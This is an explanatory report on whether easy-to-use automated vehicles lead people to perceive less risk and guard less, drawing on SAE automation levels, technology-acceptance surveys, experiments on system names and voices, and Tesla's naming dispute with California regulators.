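# Ease of Use, Lost Driver Control and Risk Awareness in Automated Vehicles

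## The claim and the terms it depends on

Automated vehicles are cars, shuttles and other road vehicles in which a computer system does some or all of the driving. The simplest systems hold a car in its lane and keep its distance from the traffic ahead while a person watches. The most advanced drive without any help from the people inside, and some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. Manufacturers try to make all of them easy to use. Since at least 2017, safety researchers and motoring journalists have worried that people who find a system effortless may stop thinking about what can go wrong. A related worry is that people in a vehicle without a steering wheel have little means of correcting its mistakes.

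The worry about ease is a claim about causes, and it runs through four links:

1. A system becomes easier to use.
2. Because it is easy, people judge that it carries less risk.
3. Because it seems less risky, they guard against harm less: they watch the road less closely, or leave the seat belt off.
4. Because they guard less, more people get hurt.

Few people have stated the whole chain. Adrian Lund, then president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, came close in Fortune's *This Is What People Say They'll Do Instead of Driving* (2017). He argued that whenever engineers take some of the work out of driving, "people are going to pay a little bit less attention when they're driving." His argument leaves out perceived risk. In The Truth About Cars' *Annoy the Driver* (2020), David Harkey, a later IIHS president, instead blamed the automation's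 sophistication and reliability, which he said make it harder for drivers to stay focused on what the car is doing. The Truth About Cars' *Autonomous Features Are Making Everyone a Worse Driver* does include perceived risk. It says new owners start out wary, but within a few weeks the wariness gives way to complacency (monitoring a system too little because it usually works). The article offers no data for that timetable, but IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports a similar pattern. Drivers who had just received their cars showed about as many signs of disengagement with the automation on as with it off. After a month, they were much more likely to lose focus or take their hands off the wheel when using it.

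These versions give different causes: less driving work, better reliability and longer experience. None of them is quite ease of use, which in research on technology acceptance means how little effort a person thinks a system takes to learn and operate. Ease of use is easily confused with less driving work because one system can offer both. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) reports that Mercedes's new MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, due in both countries in the first half of 2027, starts at the press of one steering-wheel button while the navigation is giving directions, which makes it easy to use. The system then changes lanes, turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights, which makes the driving itself easier. A car could have either without the other. For example, a cruise control can save the driver a good deal of work but be hard to switch on.

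The distinction matters most at the last link. Suppose the harm from a supervised system is roughly the number of dangerous errors it makes, times the share of them the driver fails to catch, times the damage each missed error does. Suppose also that a system makes 10 dangerous errors over some distance and its driver misses 5 percent of them. If engineers reduce the errors to one over the same distance and the driver, now bored, misses 25 percent, harm halves. If they instead only simplify the buttons and menus, and that alone leads the driver to miss 25 percent, harm is five times as high as it was originally. The numbers are invented, but they show why Harkey's observation about attention does not by itself mean more crashes, while a loss of attention caused by simple controls would have no drop in errors to offset it.

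### Three roles for the person in the car

The risks a person should guard against depend on their job in the vehicle. People usually describe that job using the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from SAE International, an association of engineers, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Driving here means steering, managing speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The level depends on which of these tasks the person does and which the system does, and on who takes over when the system cannot continue.

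At Level 2 the system steers and manages speed, while a supervising driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the best-known example on sale. In *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro. It's Like Tesla FSD*, Hogan points out that a person using either Tesla's system or the new Mercedes one is still legally driving and has to pay attention. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes representatives call the system they have chosen for the 2026 S-Class in the US "Level 2++". SAE International rejects fractional levels because they blur who is responsible for what, and the plus signs don't reduce the driver's duty.

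At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the person becomes a fallback-ready user. They may look away, but they must take over when the system asks or when something in the car has plainly broken. Few people hold this role in late 2026. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW does not offer Level 3 on the facelifted 7 Series and cites weak demand. Mercedes has paused Drive Pilot, which InsideEVs described as the only Level 3 system in the United States. The current examples are Chinese pilot fleets. BAIC's Level 3 Arcfox AlphaS cars have run on designated Beijing routes since January and had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). When Changan's Deepal brand put 46 Level 3 cars on the road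 in Chongqing, it allowed only professionally certified drivers to operate them (Caixin Global, 2025). For the general public, the claim about ease therefore applies mainly to the roles on either side of this one.

At Levels 4 and 5 the system does all of the driving and handles its own failures by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state, such as on the shoulder with the hazard lamps on. Level 4 works only within set limits, such as one city, while Level 5 works wherever a typical human driver could cope. Everyone on board, including anyone in the driver's seat, is a passenger with no driving duty while the system is on, as in a driverless taxi. Mercedes has begun public road trials in Abu Dhabi of a Level 4 prototype built from an S-Class, WardsAuto reports.

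The levels in the scheme describe features, so one car can have features at several levels, and the same person can be a driver on the way to the motorway, a passenger on it and a driver again at the exit. A person's role is what the design expects of them, regardless of what they actually do. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, and a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. The claim about ease concerns this gap between role and behaviour.

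### Risk, guard and trust

Actual risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and perceived risk is a person's estimate of both. Either can change without the other. A fall in perceived risk is a mistake only when it is larger than the fall in actual risk. Someone who relaxes because their car has become safer has noticed a real reduction in risk.

"Guard" here means whatever a person does about risk, such as watching for hazards and staying ready to brake or steer for a supervising driver, or things like wearing a seat belt or deciding not to ride for a passenger. This difference limits the claim's scope. A passenger who reads for the whole trip has not let their guard down, because watching the road was never their job and would seldom help.

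A person's perceived risk can fall without their guard dropping. A rider who has come to think driverless taxis are perfectly safe may still fasten the seat belt from habit, or because the car will not set off otherwise. An experiment reported by InsideEVs may show the same in supervising drivers. It tested how well they had noticed a bear that the experimenters added to the drive. Drivers who already knew Level 2 systems were most aware of the bear with the system on. Drivers new to such systems were least aware with the system on, and did better without it. The experienced group presumably felt more at ease, yet they noticed more. But the experiment measured awareness, so it is a guess that those drivers also saw less risk. The result also fits poorly with the IIHS finding that focus slips after a month of use.

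Trust differs from perceived risk, although surveys often find that the two are correlated. *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) adopts a standard definition of trust as the attitude that the automation will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. In the paper's model, trust is a belief about the system, and the feeling of safety, which includes perceived risk, results from that belief. Ease of use might therefore make people trust a system more by making it seem competent, or it might simply make them comfortable.

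The same study gives a reason to doubt that perceived risk is the full explanation. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or the test version of Full Self-Driving, and found that correctly understanding what the system could and could not do did not guarantee that people used it properly. The driver in the title knows that he or she trusts Autopilot too much, and still uses it too liberally. The interviewees came largely from online interest groups, so they probably knew more about the systems than most owners. That makes the finding a bigger problem for the chain, because it means people can let their guard down even when they have judged the risk about right.

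### Felt and actual control

SAE International advises against using the word "control" without a qualifier because engineers, lawyers and everyone else use it differently. Saying that a driver "does not have control" can also wrongly suggest that no human has any authority left. This report therefore distinguishes felt control, a person's belief that they can influence what the vehicle does, from actual control, the ability to change what it does in time to affect the outcome.

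A supervising driver may well feel in control because the steering wheel and brake pedal work and are within reach, yet be unable to use them in time. Lund told Fortune that it was "not realistic" to think a driver who can take their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds is still in control, because such a driver will be doing something else. At 130 km/h, the top speed of the hands-free motorway system that Mercedes has announced, a car covers about 540 metres in 15 seconds. Fortune also described the 2016 crash of a Tesla into a truck, in which the driver had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of the last 37 minutes. The controls were in front of him throughout, though nobody can say what he felt. Lund's remark is now partly out of date, because some hands-free systems, beginning with General Motors' Super Cruise, use cameras to check whether the driver is watching the road. A driver who is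 watching the road with their hands in their lap may be readier to take over than one who is holding the wheel and reading a phone.

Removing the steering wheel and pedals is a separate step, and the worry about it applies to passengers. SAE International allows for vehicles designed only for driverless operation, which may have no manual controls, or controls that do not work in normal service. A few such vehicles already carry riders. Their occupants still choose the destination and may have an emergency stop, which makes the vehicle pull over if there is room or halt in its path if there is not, but they cannot swerve or brake themselves. This design would make no sense for a supervising driver, who must be able to intervene. Passengers lose a backup that the system is supposed to manage without.

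A Level 4 passenger may have less control than a working steering wheel suggests. If the passenger asks to drive while the car is in a fast convoy with small gaps between vehicles, the system may keep driving until it has left the convoy, because a human could not safely hold that spacing. A Level 3 system, by contrast, should hand over on request, partly because the person may feel a broken suspension that the system is not monitoring.

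### Two effects that pull apart

The worry about ease and the worry about control predict opposite feelings. If ease of use lowers perceived risk, people in highly automated cars should feel safer than they ought to, but if losing control raises it, they should feel less safe than they ought to. A driverless taxi without manual controls is about as easy to use as a car can be, since the rider only enters a destination, but it also gives the rider the least control. Researchers who survey people about whether they would accept automated vehicles ask about both ease and risk, so readers have to interpret the results with both effects in mind.

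The two effects probably differ in strength between roles. A supervising driver keeps the wheel and pedals, and with them most of the feeling of control, so little offsets any false comfort an easy system gives. The driver's attention also matters most in this role. A passenger with no controls has a constant reason for unease and much less to gain from being alert. For passengers, the error to worry about may be the opposite of the one in the claim, with people turning down rides that are safer than driving themselves.

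## Ease of use and perceived risk in acceptance surveys

If people think easy systems are less risky, surveys should show it. For about a decade, researchers have asked people how easy an automated vehicle would be to use, how risky it would be and whether they would want to use one, and have analyzed how the answers are related. Most of this work derives from a single model of why people adopt new technology.

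### The Technology Acceptance Model

In 1989, Fred Davis proposed the Technology Acceptance Model, which predicts people's intention to use a technology from its perceived usefulness, meaning how much they think it will help them, and its perceived ease of use. Both beliefs raise intention directly. Perceived ease of use also raises perceived usefulness, because people get less out of a tool they struggle to operate. To measure a belief, researchers ask people how strongly they agree with several statements about it, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. A typical statement about ease is "Learning how to operate the system would be easy for me".

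In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged eight such theories into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. It calls ease "effort expectancy" and usefulness "performance expectancy," though the plain words fit both models well enough, and it adds the opinions of other people and the support available.

Neither model includes danger, which matters much more for cars than for office software, so researchers studying automated vehicles added trust and perceived risk. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2019), in *The roles of initial trust and perceived risk*, did this with 216 survey responses about Level 3 cars. They treated ease, usefulness, safety risk and privacy risk as separate beliefs that raise or lower a person's initial trust in the car. Trust had the strongest effect on people's attitude to the cars, while ease and usefulness had significant but weaker effects.

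This design does not link ease to risk, so it cannot test whether one affects the other. Many surveys have the same gap. *Are men from Mars, women from Venus?* (Zhu, Janssen and Pu, 2024) surveyed 539 people for a study of driverless taxis in Chongqing and found that ease of use made people more willing to ride, while perceived safety risk made them less willing. It also treated ease and risk as separate influences on intention.

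### Reading the coefficients

Researchers usually fit these models with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates all the arrows at once. Each arrow gets a path coefficient. A standardised coefficient is the difference in the second variable, in standard deviations, associated with a difference of one standard deviation in the first, when everything else pointing at the second variable is held equal. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. In this field, a coefficient of 0.5 is large and one of 0.05 is close to nothing. A negative coefficient means that one variable is lower where the other is higher.

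*Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, a July 2026 analysis by Saravanos, used existing answers about Level 3 cars that the EU-funded L3Pilot project had collected from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries. Ease of use had a direct effect of 0.054 on intention to use. It also had an indirect effect through usefulness, calculated by multiplying the coefficient from ease to usefulness (0.112) by the one from usefulness to intention (0.382), which gives 0.043. The total effect of ease was therefore 0.097, compared with 0.825 for other people's opinions.

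Ease of use is usually a weak predictor of acceptance. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, combined 36 studies and found that trust contributed most to acceptance and ease of use least, with usefulness and perceived risk in between. Chen, Slade and colleagues (2025), in *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, combined 107 studies with 20 in-depth interviews. They also found that ease of use had a weak effect, and they identified the loss of personal control as a critical influence that the standard models leave out. This fits the suspicion that worry about losing control affects public acceptance more than ease of use does.

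Ease of use may predict acceptance poorly partly because few people doubt that driverless cars will be easy to use. In a Hungarian survey by Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues (2025), *The central role of trust and perceived risk*, people gave driverless cars an average of 5.07 out of 7 for ease and 4.5 for usefulness. Ease also seems to matter more when a human still does some of the driving. In Zhang and colleagues' 36 studies, ease had a significant effect only for partly automated vehicles, and perceived risk only for fully automated ones. *Promoting Sustainable Transportation* (2024), a survey of 392 car owners in 11 Chinese cities, likewise reports that ease becomes less important as the vehicle takes over more of the driving.

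How weak ease of use appears also depends on which paths a researcher counts. In *Psychological factors affecting potential users' intention to use autonomous vehicles* (2023), the direct path from ease of use to intention to use the cars was 0.093 and not statistically significant, but the indirect paths through usefulness and people's general attitude to the cars added up to about 0.23.

### From ease to perceived risk

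Ease of use may still change how risky a vehicle seems, even though its effect on intention is weak. Kenesei and colleagues came close to testing this in a survey of 938 people in Hungary about Level 5 vehicles. In their model, ease of use affects trust, trust affects perceived risk, and perceived risk affects intention. Their risk questions were about the vehicle itself, such as whether something was likely to go wrong and whether a malfunction might cause an accident.

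The path coefficient was 0.043 from ease of use to trust and −0.779 from trust to perceived risk, so the indirect effect of ease of use on perceived risk was −0.033. If two respondents had the same views on the car's usefulness, the support available and what their friends would think of it, but one rated its ease of use a standard deviation higher, the model would predict that this respondent's risk rating was only about a twentieth of a point lower on the seven-point scale.

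The plain correlation between ease and perceived risk in the same survey was −0.367, about eleven times as large. Most of the gap comes from usefulness. People who expected the car to be easy to use tended to expect it to be useful too (correlation 0.449), and usefulness had by far the strongest path to trust, at 0.883. Multiplying 0.449 by 0.883 and by −0.779 gives −0.31, which accounts for most of the plain correlation.

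Whether that −0.31 counts as an effect of ease depends on the model. Kenesei and colleagues let ease and usefulness correlate without assuming that either causes the other, so none of it counts. In Davis's original model, ease does cause usefulness, so much of it would count. The same 938 responses can therefore support a negligible effect of ease or a moderate one, depending on what the researchers assume before fitting the model.

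*Shaping the Future of Urban Mobility* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) includes a direct path from ease of use to perceived risk. It uses 856 valid responses to an online survey conducted in Shanghai in early 2023 about Level 4 vehicles. The coefficient was positive (0.599, p = 0.02). Among people who thought the vehicles equally useful, those who found them easier to use saw more risk, which is the opposite of what the claim about ease predicts.

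In the Shanghai model, however, the total effect of ease of use on perceived risk was negative. Ease had a path of 0.92 to usefulness, and usefulness had a path of −1.064 to perceived risk, so the indirect effect was −0.98. Adding the direct effect of 0.599 leaves about −0.38, close to the simple correlation in Hungary. On this reading, vehicles that seemed easier to use seemed less risky overall because they also seemed more useful.

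Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for the positive path. Very simple operation might make people think the technology could easily go out of control. It might also take away their sense of control, for example when there is no steering wheel, and Yu and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to keep some control devices. Their questions don't really test either explanation. The four ease-of-use questions asked whether the vehicle would be easy to learn, undemanding, easy to use in general and easy to direct. None asked about a steering wheel, and people who agree that the vehicle would be easy to direct are reporting something close to a sense of control.

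The three risk questions are a bigger problem because they covered worries about hacking, legal liability and privacy, and none was directly about crashes. The positive path from ease of use to perceived risk may only mean that people who are comfortable with computers find the vehicles easy to use and also know more about what hackers can do. This is a guess, but it fits the questions better than an explanation based on missing steering wheels.

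The estimates also look unstable. A coefficient of 0.92 between ease and usefulness means respondents barely separated the two, and when two variables overlap that much, the method can produce large coefficients with opposite signs for them. The model also has paths that were not statistically significant, through people's views on benefits to society such as fewer crashes and less pollution. Counting them brings the total effect of ease on perceived risk to about −1.03, but in this model that total should equal a plain correlation, which cannot go below −1. The 0.599 is the clearest direct estimate of the path in these surveys, but it is too unstable to reverse the claim.

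Other studies add little evidence that ease of use affects perceived risk. Yu and colleagues report that *Autonomous vehicles can be shared* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) found no significant effect of either ease or usefulness on perceived risk. In *Do two-wheeler riders propel towards autonomous driving?*, Datta, Sankeerthana and Kadali (2024) collected 1,673 responses in the Indian state of Telangana and report that ease had the most significant marginal effect on perceived risk. But one of their three statements about ease was that interacting with the vehicle "would require greater mental effort", the reverse of ease. Their risk statements asked whether people would adopt automated vehicles *even if* these performed badly or cost them money. Agreeing with those statements shows tolerance of risk, and someone who agrees may still perceive a lot of it.

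### What the surveys cannot show

All of these surveys measure what people say they would do. *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, a systematic review, covers 35 articles on cars at Levels 3 to 5 and defines acceptance as a person's attitude, intention or willingness. Most of the studies relied on self-reports. For passengers, such answers are at least relevant to the claim, because deciding whether to ride is one way of guarding against harm. The effect of perceived risk in these surveys can be small. In the Hungarian survey, the path coefficient from perceived risk to intention was −0.098, compared with 0.571 for usefulness.

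A supervising driver's intention to use a system does not indicate whether they will watch the road once it is on. Drivers who are keen to use it may also be attentive. Few of the surveys ask about Level 2, where attention matters most. Saravanos's data come from people who had just read that a Level 3 car would let them do other things while it drove.

Most respondents had to imagine the vehicle. Cai and Wang (2025) point out in *From Trial to Deployment* that studies of driverless taxis have often questioned people who had never used one. Yu and colleagues describe their respondents as people with experience of driverless rides, but they recruited them by district and neighbourhood and showed everyone a video explaining Level 4. No Hungarian respondent could have owned a Level 5 car. Under these conditions, answers about both ease of use and risk are predictions.

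Experience could change both ease of use and perceived risk. Saravanos cites a field experiment in which ease became more important to acceptance after people had used a Level 3 car, so surveys of beginners may understate its importance. The IIHS found that drivers' focus slips after a month with partial automation, a change that people who have never used the system cannot report. Some surveys do include people who have used the technology. About 60 percent of the 336 people in Cai and Wang's Wuhan survey had ridden in Baidu's driverless taxis, which then charged roughly a third of the normal taxi fare. Sensitivity to cost was among the strongest predictors of choosing the service. But the model's six factors included neither ease nor perceived risk, and respondents were still ranking ten hypothetical trips.

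The surveys also cannot show the direction of cause, because each asked its questions only once. People who find a vehicle easy to use may think it safe because the ease reassured them, or they may equally have trusted it already and so expected to have little to do. Huang (2021), in *Research on the use intention of potential designers of unmanned cars*, assumed that trust leads to ease and found a positive path between them among 202 industrial design students at one Chinese university. *Promoting Sustainable Transportation* goes further and puts perceived risk at the start of the causal chain.

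| Survey | Assumed direction of cause |
|---|---|
| Kenesei and colleagues | ease → trust → risk |
| Yu and colleagues | ease → risk, and ease → usefulness → risk |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | ease → trust, and risk → trust |
| Huang | trust → ease |
| *Promoting Sustainable Transportation* | risk → trust → ease |

The last row reverses the claim about ease, so that people find a car easy to use because they don't fear it. A good statistical fit can't distinguish between these versions, since a correlation is the same in both directions. Saravanos therefore describes his paths as associations consistent with his hypotheses, not as proof of cause.

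High ease and low risk may also be linked, even if neither affects the other, because people who like the idea of automated cars tend to answer every question favourably. In Saravanos's data, the overlap between usefulness and intention was 0.966, on a measure where 1 means the two sets of questions are indistinguishable and researchers start to worry above 0.90. Ease and available support overlapped at 0.938. The wording of the questions may strengthen the link. *Empirical evidence of bias in public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, a review of such studies, reports that only half of them published their questionnaires, and that most of those showed signs of bias such as leading questions.

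### How much of the first link survives

People who expect an automated vehicle to be easy to use tend to see less risk in it. In Hungary, perceived risk was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation increase in expected ease, and the Shanghai model implies a relationship of similar strength, though for a different kind of risk. Once usefulness is held constant, the link nearly disappears in one survey and changes sign in the other. This suggests that ease reassures people mainly by making the vehicle seem useful and competent, rather than by lowering their sense of danger directly.

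The surveys cannot show whether such reassurance is mistaken, because they have no measure of actual risk to set beside the perceived one.

Acceptance surveys also make the wrong comparison. Their path coefficients describe differences between people who hold different opinions of the same imagined car, while the claim is about how one person's perception of risk changes when engineers make a car easier to use. Testing this claim requires changing the interface, keeping the driving the same and then asking people how much risk they see.

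## How names, voices and simple controls change what people expect of the system

An experiment can show the effects of making a car easier to use. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions, so a large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the version. They have run such experiments on a driving system's name, whether it has a voice, and what people hear about it before their first drive.

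Names and voices matter to the claim because they change how much a person expects the system to manage alone, and overtrust would start with that expectation. They don't affect ease of use in the strict sense, since operating the system takes the same effort with or without them.

### Three kinds of ease

Researchers need to separate three kinds of ease of use before they can test it. Drivers may find it easy to switch the system on and hand over the driving. They may find it easy to see what the system is doing, including whether it is on. Or they may find it easy to take back control quickly and without fumbling. Acceptance surveys mostly combine these under statements such as "easy to use".

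*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) describes a modified Volvo in which drivers started a Level 2 system by pressing one steering-wheel button, and a simulated Level 3 system by holding down two buttons while a loading bar filled. The Level 2 system was therefore easier to switch on, although it required more of the driver afterwards.

Making the system easy to switch on could lower a driver's guard. A one-press start removes a moment in which the driver might ask whether the road ahead suits the system. It also makes the system worth using for a two-minute stretch, or while reaching for a phone. Making the system's status easy to see and control easy to take back should help drivers stay on guard, because it gives them what they need to act. Drivers who cannot tell that the steering assistance has switched off have no reason to steer, however attentive they are.

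Drivers often miss the moment when lane centring stops steering. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers, half of them briefed on the display icons, watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes E-Class. A small steering wheel on the car's display is green while lane centring is steering and grey when it has stopped, sometimes after a brief yellow flash. Nearly everyone could tell when the cruise control had changed speed or detected a car ahead, but most people without the briefing struggled to notice that lane centring was inactive. Many of those with the briefing did notice, though they often could not explain why it had stopped. With or without the briefing, most people were confused when a car ahead was still too far away for the system to detect.

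The volunteers were watching a screen, so the experiment measured their understanding, not their attention at the wheel. Clear displays and quick take-overs could also backfire. A screen that shows every nearby car may convince a driver that the system has detected everything, and a brake pedal within reach may make the driver feel more in control than they are. The case for clear displays and quick take-overs is based more on what a driver needs in order to act than on measurements of attention.

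### What a name suggests

In 2018, Axios' *There are no such things as self-driving cars (yet)* listed Tesla's Autopilot, Nissan's ProPilot Assist and Volvo's Pilot Assist as misleading names that add to the danger of drivers thinking their car can drive itself. IIHS tested this idea the same year in a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers, which Teoh (2020) describes in *What's in a name?*. In this survey experiment, each driver heard two of five names of Level 2 systems, picked at random, with no brand or description, and then said whether various activities would be safe while the system was on.

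InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that 48 percent of people who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent for ProPilot Assist and 27 percent for Cadillac's Super Cruise. About 800 people answered about each name, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five points. "Autopilot" also had the highest share of people who thought each of the other activities in the survey would be safe, including reading a book and texting. Six percent thought a nap would be fine, compared with 3 percent for the other names.

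People's guesses were nearly the opposite of how the systems worked. Of the five systems, only Super Cruise, which used a driver-facing camera, gave no warning when drivers took their hands off the wheel. Yet it had the lowest of the three figures above, while Autopilot, which Tesla's manual described as a hands-on feature, had the highest.

The survey is limited as evidence about the word "Autopilot" itself, because many Americans had heard of Tesla's system by 2018 and some of the 15-point gap may come from its fame. ProPilot Assist also has "pilot" in its name, yet far fewer people thought hands-off driving was safe with it, perhaps because of "Assist". Even under the more modest names, a quarter to a third of people thought hands-off driving was safe, and no name can account for that. The survey also did not record what anyone did in a car, and Teoh found that few respondents had any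 experience of driver assistance.

Manufacturers also reuse names. The E-Class in the display experiment had a Level 2 system called Drive Pilot, and Mercedes later gave the same name to its Level 3 system. A driver who used both had to watch the road with the first but could look away with the second.

### The case against Tesla's names

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles filed accusations against Tesla's dealer and manufacturer licences over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025, concluded that the terms were misleading and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

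California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. The department put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the name "Autopilot" before a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence would begin. Tesla, which had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. On 17 February 2026, the department confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that there would be no suspension.

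Tesla disputes the finding. It told reporters that "not one single customer came forward" to complain about the name, but a spokesperson would not explain how the company knew this, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). The argument is weak because drivers misled by a name usually do not know it. Tesla later dropped the Autopilot feature in the US and Canada, according to Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026). It also sued to overturn the ruling, and Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* quotes the complaint, dated 13 February, as saying that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" called the company a false advertiser.

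The DMV's decision settled whether the words misdescribed the car, but not whether they made anyone drive less carefully. A separate suit by Tesla buyers shows how hard it is to trace the effect of marketing on individuals. The buyers say Tesla misled them by claiming its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October a federal appeals court stopped them from suing as a class because they could not show that all of them had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues.

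Tesla has since changed the name in Europe too. On 6 October 2026 Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task. Within days Tesla was selling it on its European sites as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that the new German page was otherwise close to a translation of the American one. Tesla still claimed there that the system was seven times safer than human drivers, and ended the page by promoting robotaxis under the heading "The future is autonomous".

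Selling a system under different names on two continents would be a poor natural experiment on the effect of the name. *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators, who approved the system in April, stressed that their version was more restrictive than the American one. If European drivers turn out to be more attentive, the name, the software or both could be the reason.

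A label may change how easy a system seems to use, even to people who have not seen or touched its controls. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people online a short text about either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then three stories about cars that help with planning, parking and steering. The stories were identical apart from those words. The "trustworthy" group rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but not as more useful or more capable, and they were no keener to use it. This is weak evidence because only two of the 13 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce at least two in about one case in seven if the tests were independent.

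### A car called Iris

A voice could raise expectations further by making a car seem to have a mind. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) reports an experiment with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features. The third had the same automated car, but it was called Iris, was presented as female and gave almost the same explanations in a recorded human voice. Everyone drove two courses of about six minutes each. On the second, another car pulled out and hit them in a practically unavoidable crash.

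The researchers combined three signs of trust: answers to eight questions, the rise in heart rate after the crash, and how startled each person looked on video to a panel of students. On this combined measure, people with Iris trusted the car more than people with the unnamed automated car, by 0.48 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from the bodily signs, on which people with Iris were calmer by 0.68 standard deviations. The difference on the questions alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). People with Iris also blamed the car and its makers less.

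Calm may not be a good measure of trust. Heart rate and startle were only weakly correlated (0.28), and a pleasant voice might soothe people whatever they think of the driving. The experiment also changed name, gender and voice together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

The study found no sign that the voice made people less vigilant. People in both automated cars looked away from the simulator for less than 3 percent of the time. With so little distraction, the voice could hardly have reduced it, but it could have increased it and apparently did not. However, a 12-minute laboratory drive with cameras running is a poor setting for detecting carelessness.

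### Praise and warnings before the drive

What people hear about a system beforehand can affect how they drive with it. In 2018, researchers in Munich introduced 40 people to a Level 3 car in a way meant to either raise or lower their trust in it. The participants then rode along a simulated motorway for 17 minutes with another task to do. People who reported more trust looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the task.

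In one situation, drivers had to take over to avoid an obstacle. The group that had heard the favourable introduction took 1.15 seconds longer to take over on average, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 50.

These people were fallback-ready users, so they were entitled to look away, and the praise did not lead them to break any rule. But it made them slower to take over, the one thing they still had to do. At 120 km/h a car covers about 38 metres in 1.15 seconds, so a control that makes taking over a second faster could have prevented some of those crashes. In two other situations, where taking over was optional, the researchers report that the odds of overruling the system were 3.65 and 5 times higher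 in the group that had heard the praise, which is hard to reconcile with greater reliance on the car.

A newer experiment found that introductions had much less influence. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues showed 70 people a video stressing the dangers of automated vehicles, a video stressing their benefits, or no video. Everyone then watched recordings of real automated rides, one flawless and one with errors, such as a car that could not get through a construction zone. How well the car drove predicted how much people trusted it, but the information about risk did not.

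The warning may have been too mild to work. Participants were told that self-driving vehicles had 9.1 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.1, but also that the injuries were less serious in the self-driving crashes. They were also watching a screen, with no way to take over, and they rated their trust just after seeing the car do well or badly.

The findings of both experiments may be right if introductions matter most before people have seen how the car drives. But that experience can make a supervising driver less attentive. When a Level 2 system rarely makes a mistake, what the driver sees is mostly reassuring, which is one reason attention tends to fall over weeks of use.

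### Why easy things might seem safe

People judge things that are easy to process to be less risky, and this fluency effect is the psychological argument for linking ease with safety. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, asked students to imagine reading food labels and rate how harmful invented additives were, from 1 to 7. Every name had 12 letters, but some were easy to say, like Magnalroxate, and others were hard, like Hnegripitrom. In the first study, 20 students gave the hard names an average of 4.12 and the easy ones 3.70. In the second, with 15 students, the averages were 4.76 and 3.68.

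Song and Schwarz propose that people mistake ease for familiarity and treat familiar things as safe. In the second study, the students also rated the hard names as newer, which accounted for part of the difference in rated harm. Song and Schwarz also tested whether easy names make everything look better because they are pleasant to read. They gave 35 students the names of amusement-park rides, and the hard names made the rides sound both more likely to cause sickness (4.35 against 3.02) and more adventurous (4.04 against 3.06). If pleasure were the cause, the easy names should have made the rides sound more exciting as well as safer.

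The effect has not held up well. Bahník and Vranka (2015) replicated it with the original additive names but not with new ones. In an online study with 572 usable participants, the coefficient linking easier pronunciation to perceived harm was −0.48 for the original names. For 50 new names it was −0.11, which could easily be zero. In a Czech sample of 186, the corresponding coefficients were −0.15 and −0.03. Their later paper, *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (2017), found the effect with new names in one study, but only when ease of pronunciation was confounded with word length.

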